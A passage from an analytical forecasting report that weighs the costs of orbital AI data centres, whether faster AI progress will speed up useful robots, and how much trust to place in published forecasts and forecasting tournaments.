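Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use Wright's law to project launch prices, which they expect could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. They found that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. They start from Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched in total. Launching another 370,000 tons would double that total about 9.9 times, bringing the price down to roughly $200 per kilogram (1,800 × 0.8^9.9).

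Launching that much would take about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each, or 180 a year for ten years. Starship still flies far less often than that, so it would now have to average about 200 flights a year from 2027 to 2035. According to Parrack and Moorhouse, its launch sites are approved for only 145 a year.

The learning rate affects the projected price less than the number of flights does. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got rates of 18–24% from other reasonable starting points, which would put the price between $255 and $120 after the same tonnage. But if Starship flew only as often as Falcon 9 did in its first decade, SpaceX would launch a small fraction of that tonnage, and the formula would give a much higher price.

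Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimated Starship's cost from its parts, a method that depends less on the number of flights. They estimated that SpaceX's own cost would be about $460 per kilogram if it throws the rocket away, $60 if each part flies ten times and $15 if each flies a hundred times. Parrack and Moorhouse get $93 for ten flights. Customers pay more than SpaceX's cost. With a profit margin of 75%, the highest that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered, a $60 cost becomes a $240 price. SpaceX could therefore find orbital computing worthwhile years before a company that has to buy launches from it.

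### Less favourable estimates

Turyshev starts from the cost of a ground data centre's buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, which is $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips. An orbital system with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match that only if building and launching it cost no more than $250–1,000 per kilogram in total. Falcon 9's launch price alone is $3,360 per kilogram, as Tomaswick (2026) notes in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) contains the same cost range for the same mass per kilowatt, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as an independent estimate.

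If launch fell to $200 per kilogram, Turyshev's limit would leave $50–800 per kilogram to build the satellite, or about $360–2,000 per kilogram with AI1's planned mass. Halving the satellite's mass therefore lowers the launch cost and leaves more money to build each kilogram.

Parrack and Moorhouse compared the total cost over five years of a one-gigawatt data centre on the grid and in orbit, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case. The grid-connected data centre costs $37.6 billion. The orbital one costs $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers and different cooling, so launch prices explain only part of the difference between the orbital totals.

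According to Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, a later paper by Turyshev found that orbital computing would cost 19–29% more than computing on the ground, even with launch at $100 per kilogram. The costs would be equal only if electricity on the ground rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial data centres pay in states such as Texas. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that orbit would be 7% cheaper than the grid at the same launch price, so the disagreement must come from other assumptions, such as the satellite's mass, its building cost and how soon the operator replaces the chips.

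### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input at a time from a baseline of 18 kilograms per kilowatt, a launch price of $200 per kilogram, a five-year life and the loss of 9% of the remaining chips each year. The baseline launch cost is about $900 per working kilowatt per year.

| Input | Range | Launch cost per working kilowatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price per kilogram | $50 to $3,600 | $230 to $16,300 |
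| Mass per kilowatt | 10 to 59 kg | $500 to $3,000 |
| Useful life of the chips | 5 years to 2 years | $900 to $2,000 |
| Chips lost each year | None to 20% | $720 to $1,200 |
| Extra radiation shielding | None to 400 kg | $900 to $1,070 |

Launch price has by far the largest effect, mainly because today's price is so far from the threshold. Once it falls to $200, the cost of the chips matters more. At $25.6 billion per gigawatt, chips cost $5,120 per kilowatt per year over five years, nearly six times as much as launching them. Leaving them unused for six months while they wait for a rocket wastes $2,560 per kilowatt, compared with a one-off launch cost of $3,600.

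According to Tomaswick, Turyshev later found that keeping an orbiting satellite's solar panels and launching only new computing modules would cut the cargo by 43% but the cost per calculation by only 10%.

Parrack and Moorhouse based the 9% yearly loss on chip failures in a large computing cluster run by Meta. Technicians replace failed chips on the ground but not in orbit, where a failed chip's share of the solar array and radiator goes to waste. After five years, 38% of the chips would have failed, so Parrack and Moorhouse add 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

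That is probably too harsh, because most of those chips would have worked for part of the time. The average share still working over the five years is 80%, so an operator that replaced its satellites steadily would need about 25% more of them. Turyshev's formula uses this kind of average and gives a similar penalty, 27% for a loss rate of 10% a year. If the chips also fall behind newer ones at 20% a year, the penalty rises to 93%. An operator on the ground has old chips too, but can replace them without a launch.

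### Radiation tests on chips

Radiation can slowly wear out a chip, and a single particle can change a bit in its memory or calculations. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects by firing protons at Google's Trillium TPU chip. They expected a chip in orbit behind 10 millimetres of aluminium to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and one chip had no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, 20 times the expected five-year dose.

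These results depend on thick shielding. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rad for a similar orbit behind a few millimetres of aluminium, well above the dose at which the memory began to behave irregularly. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a 20-millimetre shell would cost $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram, compared with $9 million for the chips inside. However, the shell's 400 kilograms would add almost a fifth to AI1's planned mass.

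The test also produced about one undetected calculation error per 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, each chip would make about nine such errors annually. If it gave one answer a second, that would be roughly one error in every 3 million answers, which most users would never notice. But 10,000 chips training a single model together would make about ten errors an hour, any of which could spread through the model. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the error rate is probably acceptable for answering users but leave open how it would affect training.

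### Data links

Slow data links can make some kinds of work impractical in orbit, however cheap launches are. Training a large model, for example, requires thousands of chips to exchange results repeatedly. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites joined by 100-gigabit-per-second laser links. The satellite network could move data between its two halves at about 1/3,000 of the ground network's rate, or less. Van Berkel roughly estimated that training would cost at least 100 times more in orbit than on the ground.

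Google proposes flying the satellites 100–200 metres apart, which would allow links of about 10 terabits per second, 100 times faster. In a laboratory test, its researchers reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction. Van Berkel expects the network to remain inferior even with the faster links, and thinks it is optimistic to expect cheap training of the largest models in orbit even within ten years. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, is easier because the whole job could fit on one satellite.

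The link to the ground is a weaker objection. A laser has sent data down at 200 gigabits per second, but clouds and time out of sight reduce the average to 13–26. Turyshev's limit for a one-megawatt satellite is about 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. If a text answer took one watt-hour and 10 kilobytes, a kilowatt-hour of answers would need only 10 megabytes. For text, then, Tomaswick's conclusion that orbital data centres won't be answering users soon without far better ground stations seems too strong. Video would need far more data, and thousands of satellites would have to share the ground stations.

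### What the two sides disagree about

Proponents of orbital data centres argue that AI will need more power than electricity grids can supply. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, presents building in orbit as a possible way around this limit. Parrack and Moorhouse add that a company can launch many satellites under one set of approvals, whereas each new site on the ground needs its own and may face local opposition. If that is right, a company might pay extra for orbital computing to avoid waiting years for a grid connection.

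Critics reply that there are quicker ways to get power on the ground. Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 122 days, with its own gas turbines. Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. Van Berkel puts the energy bill for a one-gigawatt site at $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. Parrack and Moorhouse put the total cost of a grid-connected centre over the same period at $37.6 billion, so free sunlight alone can't save more than about 8%. Any further saving has to come from avoiding buildings and electrical equipment.

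The consultancy BCG and the industry analysts Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, also doubt that orbit will be cheaper soon.

| Source | Cost in orbit compared with the ground | When orbit becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, early 2026 | Lower within two or three years | 2028–2029 |
| Parrack and Moorhouse | 28% higher at $250 per kilogram; 7% lower at $100 | 2029–2031, if Starship stays on track |
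| Nishball and colleagues | Equal in the late 2030s | Late 2030s |
| BCG | 2.5–3 times as high today; about 1.5 times over the next decade | Not within ten years |
| Turyshev's later paper, in Tomaswick | 19–29% higher at $100 per kilogram | Only if electricity costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour |

Musk also predicted in February 2026 that within five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year. But in its filing for investors that May, quoted by van Berkel, SpaceX warned that the timeline for launching even 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

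Everyone in this dispute agrees on the Stefan–Boltzmann law and the strength of sunlight. The physical and engineering disagreements are about how light a durable radiator can be, how long chips last in orbit and how much data the lasers can carry. A few well-instrumented satellites could settle most of these within several years. Launch prices, electricity prices and the cost of mass-producing satellites are also disputed, but they depend on how companies, regulators and customers behave, so even a perfect test flight would leave most of those disagreements unresolved.

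### Possible and cheaper are separate forecasts

*Deep Tech to Space* (2026) concludes that data centres in space are technically feasible today but not yet competitive on cost. Forecasters need to keep these two conclusions separate. A forecaster could sensibly give a 95% probability to the claim that a 120-kilowatt computing satellite is physically possible. The probability that orbital computing will be cheaper by the end of 2035 is much lower, because several further conditions have to hold by then.

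Suppose there is a 50% chance that launch will cost the operator $100 per kilogram or less by that date. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance that the satellites are light and cheap enough to build, and if both conditions hold, an 80% chance that the chips last long enough. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. The forecaster might add a little for the possibility that costs on the ground rise sharply. These numbers are judgements, but writing them separately makes it easier to see which one to change when news arrives. A successful radiator test should raise the second number but have almost no effect on the first, which depends on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship.

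Neither probability is a forecast of how much computing power companies will put in orbit. BCG expects orbital computing to remain more expensive than computing on Earth for at least a decade, yet estimates that satellites could take 10–15% of the AI data-centre market by 2040, partly by serving customers whose data must not cross national borders. Parrack and Moorhouse point out that SpaceX might also sell at a loss at first to secure the market before other companies have a comparable rocket. A question about whether orbital computing is "cheaper" should therefore specify the operator's cost or the customer's price, and the kind of work.

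## Whether faster progress in AI makes the old record a poor guide

A forecaster who expects a robot to be late because earlier robots were late assumes that the causes of delay haven't changed. That assumption would be wrong if limitations in AI caused most of the past delays and AI is now improving much faster. There is good evidence that AI is improving faster, but it is harder to show that its limitations caused most of the delays.

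### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, but AI experts also underestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

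Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. By contrast, the "complete autonomy" that Elon Musk promised in two years took ten, and even then it arrived in only a few areas.

These forecasts concern software, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. So far, then, the surprise has been in what AI can do on a computer.

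The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

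White-collar work doesn't include lifting, driving or repairing. The milestone the Forecasting Research Institute asked about in June 2026 also covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. Applying either group's dates to robots requires a further argument about how progress in software leads to better machines.

### How AI could multiply robots

The AI Futures Project made such an argument in its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025. In the scenario, factories in the United States and China produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. A fully automatic robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow even faster.

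The scenario makes several strong assumptions. In it, AI is far better than the best humans in every field by mid-2028. Governments waive the usual rules in special economic zones, investors put in trillions of dollars, and AI directs human builders through phones and smart glasses. Companies convert existing factories, as carmakers did in the Second World War. The one-year doubling time is based partly on the observation that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

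A million robots a month could also mean very different things, depending on the kind of robot. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that makers built 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, which is already nearly three million a month. If the scenario's robots were all humanoids, output would have to rise almost 190-fold from Counterpoint Research's count for the third quarter of 2026, doubling about every 3.7 months until the end of 2028.

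The scenario's predictions have been good so far, but progress has been a little slower than they implied. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 75%, the scenario's production of a million robots a month would move from the end of 2028 to early 2030. But according to the November update, AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario, and factories may not expand as fast as either measure implies.

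AI 2027 refers readers to similar work by the research organisation Forethought on an "industrial explosion". The economics are set out more fully by Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which assumes no superintelligence and no new technology. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues in three steps:

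1. An AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.
2. The hardware is good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater and perform surgery.
3. Once factories can make their own workers, output can go back into building more factories, and growth compounds.

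To estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, Binder used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Based on these tables, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take 20 months.

The tables give a similar answer to the comparison with a car factory, even though they include the mines, power stations and suppliers that the comparison leaves out. The result depends almost entirely on the first step, and a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change it.

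Binder gives no date for AGI and says current systems are not close to it. After it arrived, the economy's total output would take several years to double, because so few robots and machine tools exist today. Electricity generation would need about four years. Robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years.

### Touch, wear and construction time

The best-known reply to the first step is Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and many companies expect it to do the same for robot hands if they collect enough video of people working. Brooks argues that the earlier successes benefited from decades of engineering work on recording, compressing and replaying sound and pictures so that people could still understand them. Writing does something similar for language,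 he argues, but nobody has comparable technology for touch.

The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman picked a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled several matches and took about four times as long. Video of her hands would have recorded her movements but not the pressure and slipping that guided them.

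The experiment shows that touch makes people much faster, but she still lit the match without it. Remote operators also complete many tasks with little or no sense of touch, which is usually all that teleoperation gives them. If an operator can fold a shirt by sight, a robot can in principle learn to do the same. Brooks's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that remote operators find nearly impossible, and weak for the many they can already do.

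Brooks had cited a list of fifteen everyday challenges, a sort of Olympics for humanoids, from his colleague Benjie Holson. The company Physical Intelligence soon provided a test. In December 2025, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, it announced that its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks after fine-tuning, or extra training, on those particular tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks are possible, but much weaker evidence that a robot could do the next fifteen without more training.

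Better AI also can't speed up every part of a project. Suppose a robot needs three years of work on its software and three more for durable hands, safety approval and a factory. If AI cuts the software work to one year, the project takes four years instead of six. Even if the software took no time, the project would take three years. ESA's ExoMars rover is an extreme case, since problems with funding, parachutes and politics caused most of its 19-year delay.

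Testing for wear is hard to speed up. A robot hand that works ten hours every weekday runs for about 2,600 hours a year. Engineers can test it round the clock, but that still takes more than 100 days, and each redesign starts the test again. Wear also affects whether early buyers recover the price of the robot. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. In October, Musk was still worried about Optimus wearing out after a month, which would be too soon to pay for itself on those figures.

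Once AI could do the work, though, wear would reduce Binder's growth rate by less. A robot that lasts a tenth as long is at worst equivalent to one that costs ten times as much, and the growth rate barely depends on the cost of a robot.

Safety could matter more, at least where robots work among people. According to Scientific American, Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but expects some state or country to allow the robots and grow rich from them. That is plausible for closed factories but less convincing for homes and hospitals, which can't use the robots just because a neighbouring state allows them.

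If robots could do most manual work, the returns would be so high that capital would probably not be scarce, but building factories would still take time. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory takes 6–9 months at best in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take 6–10 months. The scarcest parts, precision gears, limit current production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

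Denain and Rivière supposed that at the end of 2027 robots became useful enough to create enormous demand. In that case, makers could clearly be producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, by their estimate. They considered 5–10 million plausible and thought more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, so better AI could push production higher.

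Binder's forecast of tens of millions within a few years is only a few times higher. The two sides disagree much more about when robots will become useful enough to start such a boom. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that this was a "few-years-away problem". Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoids, even with minimal dexterity, were more than ten years away.

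### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Experiments with robot-control models offer the most direct evidence on that question. Most of these models turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements of the robot's arms.

For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. They succeeded consistently at jobs that often took two to five minutes. But the score was the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%.

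The researchers also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of examples the same. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104 places, the robot did about as well in unfamiliar mock homes as a version trained in those homes. A robot may therefore need data from hundreds of homes, but it doesn't need data from every customer's home.

Other results from 2025 were less encouraging. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* tested four models on cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best, an earlier Physical Intelligence model called π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in familiar conditions and about 58% with unseen objects in new positions. A smaller model called ACT fell from 48% to 5%. The other two succeeded only about 13% of the time even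 in familiar conditions.

By April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) could do some tasks absent from its training. It folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. But BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* reported that the model couldn't carry out a complex job, such as making toast, from a single command. Its success rate on an air-fryer task rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent half an hour improving the instructions.

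The air-fryer result supports the optimists more than it may seem to, because a better language model could rewrite instructions and break a job into steps. Progress in ordinary AI should therefore help robots with those problems almost at once. It would help much less with a robot that understands the instruction but can't grip the handle.

### How results grow with data

If robots lack data, the important question is how quickly more of it helps. Three studies from September and October 2026 tested this in different ways:

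- For *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), researchers trained a model on up to 30,000 hours of data and tested it on a wide range of skills, with no extra training for the test tasks.
- For *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), researchers taught a two-armed robot to fold clothes from human demonstrations. They varied the clothes' size and colour and the robot's starting position slightly.
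- For *LAPT-Scale* (2026), researchers kept the robot data fixed and added video of people. The model learned from changes between video frames, and the researchers tested it 20 times on each of three tasks.

| Study | Hours of data and success rate |
|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0*, untrained tasks | 300: 17%; 1,200: 23%; 5,000: 27%; 30,000: 44% |
| *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation*, folding | 30: 34%; 120: 84%; 160: 82% |
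| *LAPT-Scale*, added human video | 0: 55%; 1,000: 63%; 3,000: 80%; 5,000: 85% |

The *LAPT-Scale* result counts against Brooks's scepticism about video. A rise from 55% to 85% over 60 trials is too large to be chance, though the difference between 80% and 85% could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers used the same videos with labels for hand movements, success rose to 75% at 3,000 hours and fell to 55% at 5,000. Video can clearly help, but how much it helps depends on what the model extracts from it.

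The folding robot stopped improving after 120 hours because its remaining failures began in situations missing from the demonstrations. The researchers concluded that people would have to correct the robot while it worked. This gives companies with remote staff an advantage, since every correction can become training data.

*GE-Act 2.0* is closest to what a general-purpose robot would need. Between 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, success rose by about 22 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, the model would reach 95% success at about 7 million hours. If it instead improved at the average rate over the whole range, 13.5 points, it would need about 180 million hours.

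Tesla plans to have at least 10,000 Optimus robots practising tasks. At 20 hours a day each, they would collect 7 million hours of data in five weeks and 180 million in two and a half years. Neither figure is a forecast, because success rates can't rise in a straight line past 100%, a robot's own practice may teach less than human demonstrations, and the larger *GE-Act 2.0* runs were not matched for computing power. Still, it looks as if a rich company could end the shortage of movement data within a few years. That does not apply to touch data, because robots without good touch sensors would collect none.

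Some skills hardly improved at all. The *GE-Act 2.0* robots failed at working a zip in all 240 attempts across every amount of data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) suggests why fine work might be so hard. Its researchers measured how much data robots needed to insert a peg, stack blocks and roll a ball to a given tolerance. They found this relationship:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

N is the amount of data, P is the permitted error, and a, b and c are constants for the task and the desired success rate. As P shrinks towards c, the data needed grows without limit. If c is 1 millimetre and reducing P from 5 millimetres to 3 takes ten times as much data, reducing it from 3 to 2 takes a further hundred times as much. Unlike more data of the same kind, better sensors or training methods could lower c.

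Better methods can also reduce the need for data. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a different approach to early training raised the score on long tasks with unfamiliar objects from 47.5% to 82.5%. AI that did the work of robot-learning researchers could look for such improvements much faster than people, but it would still have to test them on real robots.

All these percentages are uncertain. A robot that succeeds in nine of ten trials could have a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports that performance in unfamiliar conditions rises very regularly between 200 and 3,000 hours, but this trend is based on only five data points. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that controlled studies remain rare and that lower error in training doesn't yet reliably predict success on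 a real robot.

### From success rates to time between failures

A customer cares more about how long a robot works before someone has to help it, but makers seldom publish that time. The success rate and cycle time give a rough estimate. Figure's robots at BMW took 84 seconds per cycle. At 95% success, a robot with that cycle time fails once every 28 minutes. It needs a success rate of nearly 99.8% to fail only once in a ten-hour shift.

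Moving from 95% to 99.8% success means removing about 24 of every 25 failures. None of the success rates above for unfamiliar conditions is close to 99.8%. Robots do better in familiar conditions. The researchers who trained the folding robot found that a model with 85% success in slightly varied conditions could exceed 95% in the conditions it had trained on. Factories can keep conditions familiar, so they are likely to get reliable robots years before homes do.

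A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence in February 2026 reported higher success rates and faster work with each new model. The customer also said the latest model was less tiring for its "remote intervention team", so people were still intervening when the robots needed help.

Installation may also be speeding up. AgiBot told the Shanghai government that its first factory workstation took about four months to bring into use, and later copies took one to two weeks. This supports the idea that robots could spread quickly across many similar factories when they do the same job. It doesn't show how long AgiBot would need for a different job.

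### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at reasoning tests more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard, but it may need less computation. Brooks's point about data is another reason. People have written down much of their reasoning but almost nothing about how hard they grip a cup.

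The paradox still holds for many tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The same month, *GE-Act 2.0* reported those 240 failures with a zip.

Moravec's paradox has weakened in some areas. Robotaxis see and move well enough to carry passengers through city traffic, and robots can fold laundry and tidy unfamiliar rooms. Tasks that require a sense of touch, fine precision or very few mistakes remain the hardest. The paradox also helps predict which skills are likely to come later, but not how much later. A forecaster who treated it as a fixed limit in 2018 would have been as wrong about robotaxis as Brooks was.

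An AI able to do every remote job might not be able to run a robot. Few office jobs require reacting to a slipping object within a fraction of a second, whereas the model π0.5 sends its robot 50 commands a second. A system could meet the AI Futures Project's definition for white-collar work and still need a separate controller for the robot's hands, trained on data that somebody has to collect.

Faster progress in AI is a good reason to expect demonstrations of new skills earlier than the old record implies, and a fairly good reason to expect earlier use in factories. It is a weak reason to expect earlier use in homes, where unfamiliar objects, rare failures and safety all matter at once.

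### What to look for by the end of 2027

The thresholds in the table are judgements, chosen so that the two sides should expect different results.

| Measure | Favours much faster progress | Favours the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the *GE-Act 2.0* tasks without extra training | Above 80%, including zips | Below 60% |
| Twenty common chores in ten unfamiliar homes, one command each, no remote help | At least 90% completed | Below 60%, or no independent test |
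| Humanoids doing three different jobs for a paying customer | More than 100 hours between human interventions | Less than one ten-hour shift |
| Share of humanoid shipments going to factories and warehouses | More than half | Still below a quarter |

Suppose the optimists' view implies a 60% chance that a robot will pass the test in homes by then, and the sceptics' view implies 10%. A forecaster who starts by giving the two views equal odds should raise the optimists' view to 86% if a robot passes, since a pass is six times as likely on that view. If none passes, the forecaster should lower it only to 31%, because the optimists' view also implied a 40% chance of failure.

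The arrival of AI that can replace AI researchers would be a separate test. If such AI arrived in early 2027 and robots' success rates kept rising at their old pace for the rest of the year, that would be strong evidence that physical work, rather than a shortage of good ideas, was holding robots back. If it arrived in November 2027, the end of the year would be too early to tell, because a new robot hand or factory takes more than a month to build.

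## Weighing other people's forecasts

Someone has usually published a forecast already. How much weight it deserves depends on the method behind it, what the forecaster gains by publishing it, and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

### Companies, banks and research firms

A company's target usually begins as an internal plan. Managers know which parts keep breaking and which permits are close, so they could forecast their own launches better than anyone outside. But announcing a bold target immediately helps the company raise money and hire engineers, while the consequences of missing it come later and are often small. Tesla's market value rose many times over during the decade in which Elon Musk missed nearly every date he set for self-driving. US law also shields companies from many investor lawsuits over statements about the future if they attach proper warnings.

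A wide gap between a chief executive's prediction and the warnings in the company's filings to investors, as with Musk and SpaceX on orbital computing, is a reason to distrust the predicted date. This is true even though lawyers write those warnings to prevent lawsuits and so tend to include every risk.

Bank analysts typically estimate how many buyers a product could have, what it will cost and how quickly people will adopt it. Their banks may earn fees from selling the same companies' shares, which gives the analysts a reason to be optimistic. Analysts also risk more by being wrong alone than by being wrong together, so their estimates tend to cluster. Agreement among five banks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasters. Market-research firms survey manufacturers and suppliers, sell the full report and publish the headline number for free as advertising,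 which attracts more attention when the number is large.

Forecasts for humanoid robots were too low, although all these incentives suggest they should be too high. Morgan Stanley had to more than triple its figure for China in 2026. Knowing what a forecaster gains is therefore not enough to tell which way the forecast will miss, and the firm's earlier numbers are a better guide.

### The Wharton tournaments

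Participants in a forecasting tournament enter probabilities for a set of questions. The organisers combine these into a crowd forecast and rank the participants by accuracy. Participants mostly compete for reputation, so they have little reason to exaggerate in either direction.

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School held two forecasting tournaments on electric and self-driving vehicles with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters. In the first, from spring 2016 to 1 January 2017, 1,530 people made over 9,500 forecasts on 13 questions, four of them about self-driving (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017, *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*). In the second, from July 2017 to August 2018, nearly 1,600 people made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of them about self-driving (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde,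 in a summary with the same title).

When the questions in the second tournament closed, the crowd favoured the right answer on 15 of the 17. It had favoured that answer from the start on only five of them, while on five others it shifted sharply and on the remaining five it shifted gradually. The crowd's early forecasts were therefore much less useful than the final count suggests.

| Question | Crowd's early view | Crowd's late view | Outcome |
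|---|---|---|---|
| Will China sell 500,000 electric vehicles in 2016? | About 80% | 7% | Yes (507,000) |
| Will Google announce public tests of driverless cars before 2017? | 30–50% | Falling steadily | No; it did so in April 2017 |
| Will General Motors test a self-driving car in New York City before April 2018? | 70% | Near zero | No |
| Will Waymo open a driverless service before July 2018? | About 75% | 15% | Yes |
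| How many self-driving crashes will California record in the first half of 2018? | Fewer than 10 | 20–29 | 26 |
| How many companies will hold California permits for driverless tests on 1 July 2018? | One to three | None | None |

On the Chinese and Waymo questions, the crowd first favoured the right answer and then moved to the wrong one. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the crowd ended up favouring the right answer on all 13 questions of the first tournament. That can't be correct, because the crowd gave the right answer on Chinese sales only a 7% chance, and the organisers had voided another question after the US Department of Energy changed how it counted.

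The Waymo question also shows how much a forecast's score depends on the question's wording. Rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program counted, although the company chose who could join, and an employee could be in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. The organisers settled the question as a yes in March 2018, so a forecast of 15% received a penalty of (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. If the question had required a service open to everyone with no employee aboard, it would have settled as a no, and the same forecast would have received a penalty of 0.02.

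The crowd's other error was overestimating deliveries of Tesla's Model 3. Most forecasters relied on a news organisation's tracker, which estimated production, not deliveries. They expected 36,000 to 43,000 deliveries in the year to July 2018, but Tesla had delivered only 28,394. Averaging nearly 400 forecasts did not remove the error because so many people had made the same mistake.

Some individuals did seem to have lasting skill. Three of the ten best forecasters in the first tournament were among the ten best in the second, although only 143 people took part in both. Their results across both tournaments are a better reason to trust them than success on a single question, where an extreme forecast can score best by luck.

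### Why a good year says little about a decade

Later questions covered even shorter periods. Good Judgment Open's *Between 8 March and 31 December 2019, how many accidents* (2019) concerned fatal US crashes involving a self-driving vehicle in autonomous mode. The 325 forecasters gave a 94% chance of there being none, which was the official answer. The forecast was good but not difficult, because there had been only one such death before, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The answer depended on excluding driver assistance, because a Tesla using Autopilot ran a red light in California on 29 December 2019 and killed two people.

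In June 2022, a crowd of 76 people forecast how many crashes California would record that month for companies testing self-driving cars. The question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record for June* (2022), offered five ranges. The crowd gave 41% to 15–19 crashes, its favourite, and 32% to 10–14, the correct range. Adding up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all five ranges gives a penalty of 0.67, only slightly better than the 0.80 for giving each range 20%. The count was hard to predict one month ahead, even with years of earlier reports to consult.

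Success on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about the 2030s. Suppose one forecaster thinks a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving each year and another thinks 15%. A year without a breakthrough shifts the odds toward the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.12 (0.95 ÷ 0.85), even though the first view implies a 40% chance of a breakthrough within ten years and the second implies 80%.

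A tournament participant forecasting a permit three months ahead can check who has applied and how long earlier applications took, but a forecast for 2036 depends on products nobody has designed and laws nobody has proposed. Tournament crowds also improve their forecasts as news arrives, whereas someone deciding today whether to build a factory has to rely on the first estimate. Skill may not carry over between subjects either. Todd found that superforecasters with excellent records on geopolitics underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

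### Paul Christiano's bet

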